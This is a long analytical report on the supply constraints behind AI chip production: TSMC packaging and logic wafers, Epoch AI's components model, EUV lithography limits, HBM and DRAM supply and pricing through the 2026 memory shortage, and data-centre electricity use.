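Fixed lags work badly when chips wait between stages. According to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), Nvidia ordered H100 wafers in 2023 well before anyone could package them. TSMC had spare capacity because demand for phones and computers was weak, so it processed the wafers almost to completion and stored them. A fixed lag of ten weeks before the sale would be about right for the final steps on these wafers, but would date most of the factory's work much too late.

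#### Unfinished and unsold chips

Counting only sales would also miss chips that are still in production or in storage. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 listed $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of unfinished goods and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Accountants value this inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI estimates the share that belongs to AI chips and divides it by the production cost of one chip. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock, probably for Chinese customers. At a production cost of $3,480 each, they account for about $2.4 billion of the finished goods.

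Unfinished chips are harder to convert because some have only their logic dies, while others are already in packaging. Epoch AI estimates that a chip spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final tests. It therefore assumes that 70% of the unfinished chips have reached packaging, with a range of 55% to 82%. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the inventory includes some work done after December, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure for the end of 2025 may be too high as a result.

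Epoch AI used different methods for the other companies. It could estimate AMD's sales for early 2026 from AMD's published results. Most of AMD's unfinished chips from December would appear in those sales, so adding them separately would count them twice. The model therefore adds only AMD's unsold finished chips and the memory it had bought in advance. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips make up 40% of AMD's inventory, with a range of 15% to 70%. Google's and Amazon's accounts don't include the stocks held by their manufacturing partners, so Epoch AI projects the two companies' next quarter of chips instead. It expected Google to receive 441,000 TPUs in early 2026, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

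#### The H20 write-down

Some chips were never sold, including the H20s left over after the export restrictions of April 2025. Epoch AI estimated their number by dividing Nvidia's $1.9 billion inventory write-down by the production cost of about $2,900 per H20, which gives about 650,000 chips. Other reports give similar numbers, which supports Epoch AI's estimate of the production cost.

Nvidia had been selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter, so the unsold chips amounted to nearly two quarters of sales. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished about three-quarters of them between February and April 2025, so factories would have used most of the inputs between December and February, when packaging capacity was tightest. About 30 packages of the H20's size fit on a wafer, so the unsold chips would have taken roughly 22,000 wafers, or nearly a tenth of TSMC's packaging capacity over the two quarters.

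### The 2025 results

According to Epoch AI's model, the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's packaging capacity and 10% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025. Nvidia alone used 58.5% of the packaging capacity and 7.4% of the wafers. The group's share of wafers rose from 7.1% in 2024. Its quarterly share of packaging capacity fell from 98–99% in the winter of 2024–25 to 83–86% after March, as TSMC opened new lines.

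Outside estimates of packaging demand are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JPMorgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. For AMD in 2025, JPMorgan estimated 52,000 and Epoch AI 55,000. The largest disagreement is over Google in 2025, with JPMorgan estimating 96,000 wafers for Broadcom and Epoch AI estimating 81,000 for Google's TPUs. Broadcom's work for other companies may explain part of the gap.

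Both shares are lower than those in Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, which covers the same year. The two calculations use different inputs:

| | *AI chip supply chain constraints* | Components model |
|---|---|---|
| Lag for logic | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Unfinished chips already in packaging | 50% | 70% |
| Supply of advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million | 3.8 million |
| Supply of packaging wafers | 580,000–625,000 | About 640,000 |
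| Designers' share of logic | About 12% | About 10% |
| Designers' share of packaging | Over 90% | About 87% |

The supply totals differ mainly because they cover different months. Epoch AI's article starts with the chips of 2025 and measures supply over the months when their inputs were made, roughly September 2024 to August 2025 for logic. The model counts inputs used in the calendar year. Supply was growing fast, so the article's earlier period contained fewer wafers. Dividing the model's demand by the article's supply would raise the logic share from 10% to about 11.5% and the packaging share from 87% to 93%. The supply totals can explain most of the difference between the shares, although the two calculations also treat inventory differently.

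Epoch AI's figures also differ elsewhere. Its FAQ gives a logic lag of 12 weeks, and its announcement of the model gave a figure of about 11% of logic for 2024 and 2025. The broad result is the same in every version, but a forecaster who compared the article's 12% with the model's 10% could mistake a change of method for falling demand.

### How fast packaging has grown

TSMC's packaging capacity increased almost fivefold in two years. These are the estimates behind Epoch AI's straight lines, in wafers a month:

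| End of year | Range | Midpoint | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 100,000 | 1.4× |

Monthly packaging capacity rises by roughly 23,000 to 33,000 wafers each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. In 2026, TSMC could package about 1 million wafers, 1.6 times as many as in 2025. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and AI's share of packaging stays the same, each packaging wafer will have to carry over 50% more computing power than in 2025.

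TSMC may also add capacity faster. Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) reports the bank's forecast of 160,000 to 170,000 wafers a month by 2027. To get there from 100,000 at the end of 2026, TSMC would have to add twice as much capacity in a year as it ever has. Converting existing buildings makes this more plausible. One of the new sites is a former display factory, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) forecasts that it will handle over 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026.

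Companies other than TSMC also package AI chips. iTiger reports a JPMorgan forecast that outside contractors will handle 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, at least for the stage that joins dies to the interposer. DIGITIMES predicted in 2025 that the world's capacity for CoWoS and similar methods would reach 1.313 million wafers in 2026. That is about 30% more than the estimate for TSMC alone, so forecasters need to check whether a figure covers TSMC or the whole world.

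Fewer packages will fit on each wafer as they get larger. Chipmakers measure packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 858 mm². A B200 package covers about 3.5 reticles. TSMC plans to produce 14-reticle packages in 2028, according to Chippub. Only three or four rectangles that large fit on a round wafer, and the area around them is wasted. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes this waste as one of the limits that AI packages are now reaching.

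A forecaster who still assumed 15 packages per wafer would overestimate the number of chips about fourfold. The error in computing power would be much smaller, because each large package would hold about ten logic dies, giving 30 to 40 dies per wafer, compared with 30 for the B200.

### How fast logic output can grow

Epoch AI's supply estimates add up to about 2.5 million advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Factories can't sustain that growth for long without new buildings. The estimates are of shipments, not capacity, so part of the increase may have come from lines that had been partly idle. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC's 5 nm lines were running at under 70% of capacity in mid-2023.

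AI designers use only a tenth of the wafer supply, so they can also expand by taking wafers from other products. If their demand for wafers doubled every year while the supply grew by 20%, their share would rise from 10% to 17% after one year, 28% after two and 46% after three, and they would need the entire supply in about four and a half years.

On the newest lines this is happening much sooner, because Nvidia's Rubin and other new AI chips use the 3 nm process. The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are much larger than Epoch AI's 10% for 2025, partly because they exclude the 5 nm lines and may include AI-related chips other than the main processors. SemiAnalysis also calculates that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers for smartphones to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips, though little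 output would be left to move once AI's share reached 86%.

TSMC had raised its 3 nm capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, but TechNode reports that this was still not enough to meet demand. Chen (2026) found in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that packaging was also tight in July and that some of the demand was moving to other manufacturers.

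Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says a new fab takes two to three years to build. Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a leading-edge fab, perhaps because its figure includes planning and the slow start of production. On either estimate, a fab that TSMC decides to build in late 2026 would add little output before 2029.

### Substrates

The interposer sits on a package substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the chip to the server's main board. The substrate's insulating layers are made of Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF), named after the Japanese company that produces it. Wallstreetcn reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts visited Asian suppliers in early 2026 and concluded that ABF substrates and HBM were the main constraints on AI chips.

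Epoch AI's model can't test this conclusion because it counts substrates among "auxiliary" parts, for which it estimates a cost but no supply. These parts came to $5.3 billion in 2025, about a tenth of the four designers' spending on components, but as with gallium, the low cost doesn't rule out a shortage.

To add substrates to the model, an analyst would need the total area that suppliers can make, the area each package uses and the yield. To estimate film use, the analyst would also need the number of layers. Larger packages use more area, so demand for substrate area could grow faster than the number of chips.

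### Lithography machines as a limit after 2028

In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel argued that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit on AI chip production will be the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

His estimate starts with one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin chips. This takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, or 1.1 million in total, and the other wafers bring the figure to about 2 million. A machine exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

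exposures per machine = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 a year

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines and that ASML can make about 70 a year, rising to slightly over 100 by the end of the decade. That would give the industry about 700 machines in 2030, enough to make chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres a year if they were all used for AI.

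The 200-gigawatt limit is a little too high even on Patel's assumptions, because machines delivered during 2030 would not work the whole year. If the number of machines rises from 600 to 700 over the year, the average is 650 and the limit is 186 gigawatts. ASML also ships each machine in pieces that take months to reassemble, which lowers the limit further. Making chips for phones and computers takes some of the machines too. If AI had 60% of them, the limit would be about 110 gigawatts.

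Even that limit is very high. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, and Patel thinks the supply of machines could support this. The limit would matter if several buyers had plans of that size. Patel mentions 100 gigawatts a year for Elon Musk and expects Anthropic and Google each to need about as much as OpenAI. Together these come to more than 250 gigawatts a year, though they are ambitions rather than orders.

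The rate of growth is a better argument for Patel's view. An increase from about 275 machines to 700 in five years is roughly 20% a year, while sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year. AI companies have made up the difference partly by taking over capacity that previously served phones and computers, which they can do only once. After that, growth would depend on more machines, faster machines or more computing power from each wafer.

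AI companies could afford to pay ASML far more to expand faster, because the 3.5 EUV machines behind a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. Epoch AI notes reports that customers have already offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. But giving a chipmaker money for machines doesn't increase the number that ASML can build. Patel says that ASML depends on thousands of suppliers, some with small, highly specialised workforces, such as the part of Zeiss that makes the optics. He adds that these firms have not yet tried to expand on a large scale because they don't expect so much demand. His forecast of about 100 machines a year therefore depends partly on the suppliers' decisions, which could change before 2030.

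The machines are also improving, which Patel leaves out for simplicity. If the average machine exposed 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the limit would rise by a third, to about 270 gigawatts. But if future logic wafers needed 25 EUV exposures instead of 20, the limit would fall to about 180 gigawatts.

Dwarkesh Patel also objected in the interview that chipmakers could go back to the 7 nm process, which can use older machines. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The newer B100 performs a little over three times as many, and some of that gain comes from better design. If a 7 nm wafer were half as useful as a modern one, he suggested, the old lines might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

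Dylan Patel agreed that this could happen if computing power became valuable enough, but he thought raw speed understates the disadvantage of older processes. A large AI model runs on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so more of the data has to travel between chips. As evidence, he said Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper generation, far more than their rated speeds suggest.

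However, that comparison partly supports the objection. Patel noted that Hopper and Blackwell use essentially the same manufacturing process, so most of the 20-fold gain must have come from better networking and design. Engineers could apply some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip, though Patel expects that others would not carry over. Older fabs could therefore raise the limit, but the size of the increase is unknown because nobody has yet built a modern 7 nm chip.

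## Memory: capacity, speed and supply

Forecasters need to distinguish three measures of memory. Capacity is the number of gigabytes (GB) a chip can hold. Bandwidth, or memory speed, is the number of gigabytes it can read per second. Supply is the number of gigabytes factories can make in a year.

Nvidia's H100 and H200 perform the same number of operations per second, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has more memory (141 GB, compared with 80 GB) and reads it faster (4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35). It can therefore do some work much faster, and it uses more of the world's memory supply.

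### Why memory speed limits text generation

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip multiplies its data by the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The weights of a large model don't fit on the logic die, so the chip must read them from HBM again at every step.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 GB, and uses all of them at every step. The memory speed then sets a maximum number of steps per second:

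H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48

H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 48 steps require about 7 trillion operations. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it would use about 0.3% of its peak speed.

Engineers use a rule called the roofline model to predict which limit applies. Ke (2026), in *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs*, states it as follows. Memory speed limits a task when

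operations per byte read < peak operations per second ÷ bytes read per second

The H100 can perform about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but generating text for one user requires only two operations per byte. Ke applied the rule to cheap computer memory that runs at half the normal speed, and estimated that a language model on an ordinary processor would slow by 40–60%, while web browsing and office work would slow by only 2–8%.

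Operators can use the chip better by serving many users at once, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to every user's text. With 10 users, it performs 20 operations per byte. An H100 would need about 300 users to reach its threshold, and an H200 would need about 210. Training processes many thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic usually limits it more than memory speed does. H100e is therefore a better guide to training than to text generation.

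### Long conversations and many users

Each extra user also takes up memory. While a model writes, it keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) notes that the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Without the cache, the model would have to process the earlier text repeatedly, and that work grows roughly with the square of the text's length. This is enough to make the cache worth keeping, though TrendForce overstates the growth when it claims that computing costs would rise "exponentially".

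The size of the cache depends on the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

For each token, the model stores two sets of numbers in every layer, called keys and values. With 80 layers, 1,024 numbers in each set and one byte per number, this cache takes about 164,000 bytes per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens then needs 1.6 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens needs 16 GB.

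Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, which the chip must also read at every step. The table shows the effect for the 70 GB model when each user's cache holds 10,000 tokens and the memory holds as many caches as will fit. The figures exclude delays in the links between chips.

| Hardware | Users at once | Steps per second | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 6 | 42 | 250 |
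| One H200 | 43 | 34 | 1,470 |
| Eight H100s sharing the model | 347 | 42 | 1,820 |
| Eight H200s sharing the model | 645 | 34 | 2,750 |

A single H200 produces almost six times as much text as a single H100, because the model's weights leave only 10 GB free on the H100. When eight chips share one copy of the weights, H200s produce only about 50% more text than H100s. How two types of chip compare therefore depends on how many chips share a model, as well as on their specifications.

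Conversations of 100,000 tokens would cut the number of users and total output by about 90% on the eight-chip systems, but the H100e count would stay the same. A forecaster who estimates how many AI agents a given stock of chips can run therefore needs to assume how much text each agent keeps in memory. That assumption can change quickly because engineers can shrink the cache by storing fewer or shorter numbers.

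AI systems also need ordinary memory, because each of their general-purpose processors needs its own. According to TrendForce, AI servers used to have one such processor for every eight GPUs, but newer designs have one for every four, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two.

### From DRAM wafers to HBM

HBM and ordinary computer memory are both forms of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make over 90% of the world's DRAM, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from a Washington policy institute. They can make either kind from their wafers, so more of one means less of the other:

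HBM output = DRAM wafers × share given to HBM × gigabytes per HBM wafer × stacking yield

Gigabytes per wafer here means the memory on a wafer's working dies before stacking. HBM dies are larger than ordinary memory dies of the same capacity, partly because they need space for the vertical connections through the stack. Ke cites an estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, the current standard for computer memory.

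Stacking yield matters because one bad connection can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of bonding properly, 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks would work. At 98% per layer, the figures would be 85% and 78%. TrendForce reports that Nvidia has considered 8-layer stacks for its Rubin Ultra chips instead of the planned 12, because of tight DRAM supply and doubts about the yield of the newest 12-layer stacks. The same number of dies would make at least 50% more stacks, but each would hold a third less memory.

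Moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM reduces total memory output. In a hypothetical supply of 100 wafers, each wafer can make 1 unit of ordinary memory or, after stacking losses, a third of a unit of HBM.

| Wafers given to HBM | HBM | Ordinary memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 80 | 86.7 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 70 | 80.0 |
| 40 | 13.3 | 60 | 73.3 |

Raising HBM's share of wafers from 20% to 30% increases HBM output by half and cuts ordinary memory output by an eighth. If HBM needed four times the area of ordinary memory instead of three, 30 of every 100 wafers would make 7.5 units of HBM instead of 10. Modellers who use an industry figure for this ratio may count stacking losses twice if they don't check whether the figure already includes them.

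The 20% starting point is close to an estimate Ke cites for all AI uses in 2026. CSIS gives a projection that data centres will use about 70% of that year's memory output. The two figures are compatible because data centres also buy large amounts of ordinary memory for their servers.

Total DRAM output is also growing. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) forecast in July that the supply of DRAM bits would rise by 24% in 2027 and that HBM would take a larger share of wafers. If that share rose from 20% to 30%, HBM output would double and output of ordinary memory would grow by about 18%. Ordinary memory would become scarcer only if demand for it grew faster than that. TrendForce expects demand to do so, and its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) predicts that the gap between DRAM supply and demand will widen in 2027.

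#### Prices and the choice of product

Memory makers also have a financial reason to limit the shift. If an HBM wafer produces a third as many gigabytes, HBM must sell for three times as much per gigabyte to earn the same revenue per wafer. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* cites TrendForce's estimate that HBM3e, the generation used in Blackwell chips, once cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. TrendForce expected the gap to narrow to between one and two times by the end of 2026.

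An HBM wafer earns 33–67% more than an ordinary one if HBM's price is four to five times as high, but 33–67% less if it is only one to two times as high. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) reports that revenue and profit margins per HBM wafer fell below those of server DDR5 in early 2026. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that the two were selling at nearly the same price, although HBM costs about three times as much to make.

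HBM prices lagged because makers set them once a year. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 purchases in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power. DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected the next round of negotiations to raise prices several-fold. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that in November TrendForce forecast a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest generation. That equals $24 to $44 per gigabyte.

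Even that may not be enough to make HBM more profitable than ordinary DRAM. The brokerage GF Securities expects ordinary DRAM to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*. HBM would have to sell for $48 per gigabyte to bring in as much revenue per wafer. Makers may still prefer HBM if they expect ordinary DRAM prices to fall afterwards or want to keep Nvidia as a customer. But a model that assumes HBM's share of wafers will always rise leaves out the incentive to move some wafers back to ordinary DRAM.

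### How Epoch AI counts memory

For logic and packaging, Epoch AI's components model counts wafers. For memory it counts dollars:

HBM demand in dollars = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Producing a million working B200s, each with 192 GB of memory, requires buying 240 million GB if the packaging yield is 80%. At an assumed $15 per gigabyte, this memory costs $3.6 billion, or about a tenth of the 2025 market for high-bandwidth memory.

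Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because its supply figures are in dollars. Micron put the world HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. To split these totals into quarters, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share. For example, if a supplier had revenue of $4.5 billion and an estimated 60% share, the market would come to $7.5 billion. If its real share were 55%, the market would be $8.2 billion, about 9% larger.

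The quarterly estimates rise from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $7.5 billion at its end, dip to $6.5 billion in early 2025, and reach $11.2 billion in the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than the estimate for any single quarter.

By this method, the four big designers bought about 66% of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and 90% in 2025, reaching 97% in the last quarter. Nvidia's HBM spending nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, and its share rose from 46% to 69%, partly because its newer chips hold much more memory. A billion gigabytes would be enough for 12.5 million H100s but only 7.1 million H200s, before packaging losses. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the move to the H200 lowers the computing power that a fixed memory supply can support.

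Growth in AI demand explains only part of the increase in the designers' share, because some of the 2024 remainder also went into AI chips. In the last quarter of 2024, that remainder was about 36% of the HBM market, or $2.65 billion, which went to other buyers or reflects errors in the estimates. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks that month. If most held 16 GB, that was about 112 million GB, worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion at $12 to $15 per gigabyte. In the next quarter, the remainder fell to 15% of the market. The controls therefore raised the American designers' share by removing Chinese buyers, who also wanted the memory for AI chips.

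Price errors can also distort the estimated shares. If Epoch AI assumed $15 per gigabyte when designers paid $13.50, a true share of 81% would appear as 90%. TrendForce's estimates for 2025 partly support Epoch AI's. TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of the market at 68%, almost the same as Epoch AI's 69%, but puts the four designers' combined share at 95%.

Memory has also become a larger share of chip costs. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13–14%. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

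When Epoch AI varies only the price of memory, the ranges are 48–56% for early 2024 and 60–67% for late 2025, so the increase looks robust. When it sets memory at one extreme and every other component at the opposite extreme, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap. Only an unlikely combination of errors would cancel the increase.

### When a price rise looks like more supply

Estimating HBM output from sales revenue can overstate it when prices rise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that factories make 1 billion GB of HBM and sell it at $15 per gigabyte, for a total of $15 billion. The next year, output rises by 24% and the price doubles, so the market is worth $37.2 billion. A modeller who still divides by $15 gets 2.48 billion GB, twice the true output. The extra 1.24 billion GB, which does not exist, would be enough for about 6.5 million B200s.

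Dollar spending is a safer measure of a designer's market share than of growth. A price rise that affects all buyers equally raises both the designer's spending and the total, so the share stays the same, but it inflates growth measured in dollars.

DRAM as a whole had such a price rise in 2026. In May, TrendForce forecast that revenue for the year would grow by 303%, to $618.7 billion. No industry can quadruple its factories in a year, so most of that growth had to come from prices. For 2027, TrendForce's November forecast was $1,153 billion, an increase of 69%, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), from a Chinese technology site. Combining this with the July forecast of 24% more bits gives

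1.69 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1.36

or a 36% increase in the average price per bit. The forecasts date from different months, so the result is approximate.

TrendForce's own price forecasts seem lower, with quarterly increases for ordinary DRAM in 2027 that start at 5–10% and shrink to 0–5%. At the midpoints, these compound to about 19%. Part of the difference is that prices rose throughout 2026, so even a flat price in 2027 would be well above the 2026 average. HBM prices should also rise faster than ordinary DRAM prices.

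In May, TrendForce forecast 2027 DRAM revenue of $903 billion. Its November forecast was 28% higher, even after a recent cut. Memory makers could not have raised their 2027 output by anything close to 28% in that time.

Higher memory prices can also distort forecasts based on the spending of cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicted that the largest cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 50% in 2027, while the share going to memory and flash storage rose from 47% to 68%. For every $100 of capital spending in 2026, they would then spend $150 in 2027:

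| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and storage | $47 | $102 | +117% |
| Everything else | $53 | $48 | −9% |
| Total | $100 | $150 | +50% |

On these figures, total spending would rise by half, but the money left for logic, buildings and power equipment would fall. The shares are uncertain. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* that the bank Macquarie put memory at about a third of AI data-centre spending. Macquarie also expected HBM prices to more than double in 2027, so it agrees with TrendForce that memory's share will grow.

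### The shortage in late 2026

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026, or from about $4.35 to $24 per gigabyte. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) took the chip prices from an earnings call by Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products. GF Securities' forecast peak of $16 is lower than the price already reached here, so the two must refer to different products or contracts, and combining them in one series would be misleading.

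Micron told the newspaper Nikkei that buyers were getting only about half of the memory they asked for, according to TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026). These requests may overstate how much memory buyers need, because buyers who expect to receive half of an order have a reason to ask for double. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding.

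Large customers have responded by committing to buy memory years ahead. *Samsung* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. SK Hynix has signed up 14 major customers and considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. Its sold-out claim includes deals still under discussion, since signed contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

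Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years, and companies that sell memory give the later dates. The table also includes the Intel chief executive's view, from Fan (2026), *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*, and TrendForce's scenarios, from Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Sells memory? | Forecast |
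|---|---|---|---|
| July | Samsung | Yes | Worse in 2027, lasting through 2028 |
| September | Intel | No | 2027 could be worse than 2026 |
| October | SK Hynix | Yes | Lasting through 2030 |
| November | Team Group | Yes | Worst until mid-2027, with balance in late 2028 at the earliest |
| November | Micron | Yes | Worse in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |
| November | TrendForce | No | Prices level off in late 2027 and fall in 2028, or start falling in late 2027 if demand is weak |
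| About 1 December | GF Securities | No | Prices halve in 2028 |

Memory manufacturers gain from a long shortage, and from customers who expect one and sign contracts early. Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, has accused the manufacturers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, though Acer buys memory and would benefit from lower prices. But the manufacturers know more than anyone else about their own orders. Intel's warning partly supports their view of 2027, but not their claims about 2029 and 2030.

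TrendForce's forecast relies on weaker demand. Consumers are buying fewer devices at the higher prices, and Chinese cloud companies began ordering less server memory, although American ones bought it instead. TrendForce also expects new factories to open by 2028. As recently as May, however, it expected prices to keep rising throughout 2027.

Lower DRAM prices in 2028 wouldn't necessarily mean plentiful HBM, since TrendForce's scenarios are for ordinary memory. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts' estimates, reported by Nikkei Asia, that supply would meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. The same article reports that output would have to grow 12% a year to close the gap but is projected to grow 7.5%. Over two years, that difference would leave supply about 8% short, not 40%. The growth rates probably refer to wafers or to the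 whole memory market, so they shouldn't be used in a model of HBM.

### Overcapacity and faster expansion

Memory makers have reason to be cautious about new factories. In early 2023, after the last boom, the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. CSIS estimates that a new plant costs $15–20 billion, and CIGI estimates that one takes at least two years to build. A company that starts one in late 2026 has to guess what memory prices will be from late 2028 onwards. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, has warned that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors had similar worries by July.

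The three big DRAM makers have the money to expand faster. TechInsights expects their DRAM businesses to have roughly $300 billion left in 2026 after paying for operations and investment, which would cover at least 15 more plants. SK Hynix made an operating profit of about $62 billion in the third quarter alone. It planned to spend at least $30 billion on new capacity in all of 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. It is also returning about $75 billion to shareholders. Some of that came from selling its stake in another company, but SK Hynix could clearly have afforded to build more.

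Long contracts also reduce the risk. Micron has signed 26 agreements with $32 billion in advance payments and financial commitments. Many run for five years and require customers to pay for the agreed amounts even if they no longer want the memory. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that such contracts are, for now, replacing the industry's usual boom-and-bust cycle. A five-year contract signed in 2026 would cover only about the first three years of a plant that opened in late 2028. It also protects the supplier only if the customer can pay, and a collapse in AI spending would hurt many customers at once.

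New plants could still be profitable if memory prices fell. If DRAM dropped to the $8 per gigabyte that GF Securities expects in 2028, it would probably still cost more than it did in October 2025, although the available prices aren't strictly comparable. SK Hynix says it will invest considerably more in 2027, but because plants take so long to build, this will have little effect on supply before 2029. For the period before then, forecasters can estimate supply from plants already under construction, improvements to existing lines and how makers divide their wafers between HBM and ordinary memory.

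## Electricity: power demand, energy use and grid connection

AI chips cannot run until their data centre has enough electricity. Published figures for that electricity are hard to compare. They may cover the energy used in a year or the power needed at one moment, and a site's average draw or the most it could draw. Some include only the chips, while others add cooling and everything else on the site.

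### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, measured in watt-hours. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), so

average power in GW = TWh per year ÷ 8.76

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) splits the total into 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres (an average of 18 GW) and 330 TWh for all others (38 GW). The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, with use by AI-focused data centres tripling to 465 TWh.

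The consultancy S&P Global's figure for 2025 is 788 TWh, much higher than the IEA's. It includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out and which probably used 150–200 TWh. The rest of the gap may come from S&P's method, which, according to Our World in Data, starts from the installed capacity of data centres and assumes how much of it they use.

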